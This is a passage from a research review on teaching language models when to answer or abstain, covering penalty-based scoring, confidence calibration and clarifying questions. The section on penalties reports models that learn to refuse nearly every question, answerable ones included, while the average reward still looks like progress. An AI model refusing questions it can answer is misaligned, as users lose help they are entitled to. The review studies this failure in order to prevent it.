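Multiplying the expected score for answering by 1 − t gives c × (1 − t) − (1 − c) × t, which simplifies to c − t. Abstaining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score exactly when c is greater than t. For the tenant, c is 0.6. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and answering scores 0.2 on average.

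The threshold should reflect how much harm an error would do. A tenant about to give up a home might want 0.95, while one who is only curious might accept 0.5. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can serve both tenants, and a test can check whether the model abstains more often as the threshold rises. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later article in Nature, develops the same argument about how tests should score errors.

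Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that these penalties and the Brier-based reward belong to one family. Suppose a model states a confidence c and a grader applies every threshold t from 0 to 1, counting the model as having answered when t is below c. If the grader weights each threshold by 2 × (1 − t), the total reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, the same rewards that Damani and colleagues use. Stating a confidence is then equivalent to choosing in advance which thresholds to answer at.

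Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover "hidden context", such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. If the grader knows which kind of phone the user meant, the penalty for wrong answers still works as a scoring rule, but the model has to estimate how often its interpretation will be right.

### How penalties can lead to refusing everything

Training with a penalty for wrong answers may not produce the optimal policy. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest, and t is 0.75. Answering everything earns an average of −0.6 per question, refusing everything earns 0, and answering only the first half earns 0.3. A model that starts by answering everything can improve its score by refusing more questions of both kinds, and may then get stuck refusing everything.

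Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why. If the model answers with probability σ, the effect of a training step on its decision to answer is proportional to σ × (1 − σ), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but its corrective effect shrinks by the same factor. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ten steps of training suppressed answers to questions that the model could still solve. The average reward meanwhile rose towards zero, so a developer watching only the reward would think training was working.

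The proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average and that the decision to answer relies on a limited signal shared between questions. The collapse doesn't occur if the decision can be adjusted separately for each question. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began answering again, so the collapse isn't always permanent.

A common training method can override the confidence threshold that the developer chose for answering. It samples a group of replies to each question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. When at most one reply in a group is an answer, the rescaling removes the size of the penalty for a wrong answer and leaves only its sign, so the effective threshold becomes 0.5.

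Other researchers report similar trouble with the simplest scheme, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) found that models abstained too much early in training and never recovered, because a model learns nothing from a group of replies that are all abstentions. *TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining with the question, from 1 if all attempts fail to −1 if all succeed. Abstaining is still the better choice only when the chance of being right is below 50%, but the model gains more from abstaining on questions it can't answer and loses more from abstaining on easy ones.

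A direct penalty for refusing answerable questions also helps. When *Abstain-R1* (2026) left this penalty out, the model handled unanswerable questions best, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply. A 1-point penalty gave higher accuracy and fewer wrongful refusals than a half-point one, and performance on unanswerable questions remained strong. Applying the penalty again requires training questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable.

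Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, using a reward like that of Damani and colleagues. They apply a confidence threshold, below which the model abstains, only after training. Because the model never abstains during training, it can't learn to refuse every question. The threshold can be changed without retraining, but the decision to answer or abstain is only as good as the reported confidence. With an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, a threshold of 0.75 doesn't reliably select answers with at least a 75% chance of being correct.

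Chen and colleagues also object that a reward based on the final answer teaches a model which questions it can answer, whether or not the passages contain the evidence. In their test on made-up news stories, where memory can't help, four methods that read the model's generated answer barely beat chance at telling sufficient from insufficient evidence (0.503 to 0.520), while RINSE reached 0.773. The result supports checking the evidence separately, but it doesn't directly measure the harm done by reward training, because those four methods weren't trained to abstain.

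### Adjusting confidence during use

Confidence trained on one kind of question may fail on another, so some researchers keep adjusting the model after release. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, do this without known answers. Their method, SECL, asks the model whether its answer is true and does the same for several alternatives. It then computes

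s = e^(P(answer)/τ) / Σ e^(P(x)/τ), summed over the answer and the alternatives,

where P is the probability of "True" and τ is a fixed setting for each model. Comparing alternatives corrects for a model's tendency to call any answer true.

If the stated confidence differs clearly from s, SECL trains the model to state a confidence closer to s. It limits each correction to 0.075, so if the stated confidence is 0.90 and s is 0.30, the target is 0.825. SECL makes these corrections in bursts of 50 questions, which start when the entropy of the model's output suggests that the type of question has changed. The researchers tested it on a stream of 2,000 questions from four sets.

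| Model | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.292 → 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.258 → 0.222 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.314 → 0.254 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.275 → 0.251 |

Calibration error fell by 56% to 78%, but discrimination worsened in three of the four models. After all the adjustments, Gemma and Phi still did slightly worse than a constant score equal to the model's average accuracy, because their Brier scores were above 0.25 and such a constant's never is. The self-assessment s was much better for deciding which answers to check, with an AUROC between 0.650 and 0.718. It takes about as much computation per question as six ordinary runs of the model, while SECL takes as much as 1.8 to 4.6 runs.

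The order of the questions also mattered. When Hedna and colleagues used the four sets in reverse order, the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.225 to 0.189.

In one variant, Hedna and colleagues replaced s with the agreement among ten samples and kept everything else the same. The ECE of Llama 3.2 3B rose to 0.432, two and a half times its value before any adjustment. The model had learned to state confidence based on how often its answers agreed, which already overstated how often they were correct.

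SECL has no access to the missing page either. If whatever makes the model repeat "30 days" also makes it rate that answer as true, s will be high and SECL will make no correction. A switch from complete to truncated leases may not even trigger the adjustment, because entropy changes little when the model answers both with equal certainty.

### Asking for what is missing

The best reply to the tenant would be something like "I can't find a notice clause. Is there a page after page four?" Asking can recover the missing information, while "I don't know" only avoids an error. Goloburda and colleagues found, using underspecified questions, that most models don't ask unless trained or told to.

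*Abstain-R1* trains a model to refuse an unanswerable question and then explain what is missing. The researchers varied how a fixed total reward of 1 on those questions was split between the refusal and the clarification. The settings with the best refusals and clarifications did not have the highest accuracy on answerable questions, so a developer has to decide how often to let the model ask for information it doesn't need.

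Hou and colleagues suggest letting the user choose from the clarifications their method has generated. In their test, offering more clarifications made it more likely that one of the resulting answers was the one the user wanted. The gain was larger for deliberately vague instructions than for AmbigQA questions, whose ambiguities are subtler. A list of options suits a question like the one about AFC, but it would be of little use for a missing lease page, because the tenant doesn't know which notice period is right.

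Grading can hide whether a clarifying question was useful. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures separately whether a model detects a missing condition and whether it abstains, and counts a request for clarification as abstention. If a tenant's question depended on a missing notice clause, "I don't know", "Which country do you live in?" and "Please attach the page with the notice clause" would all count as abstentions, although only the last would get the tenant the right answer. A fuller test would supply the requested information and check whether the model's next answer is correct.
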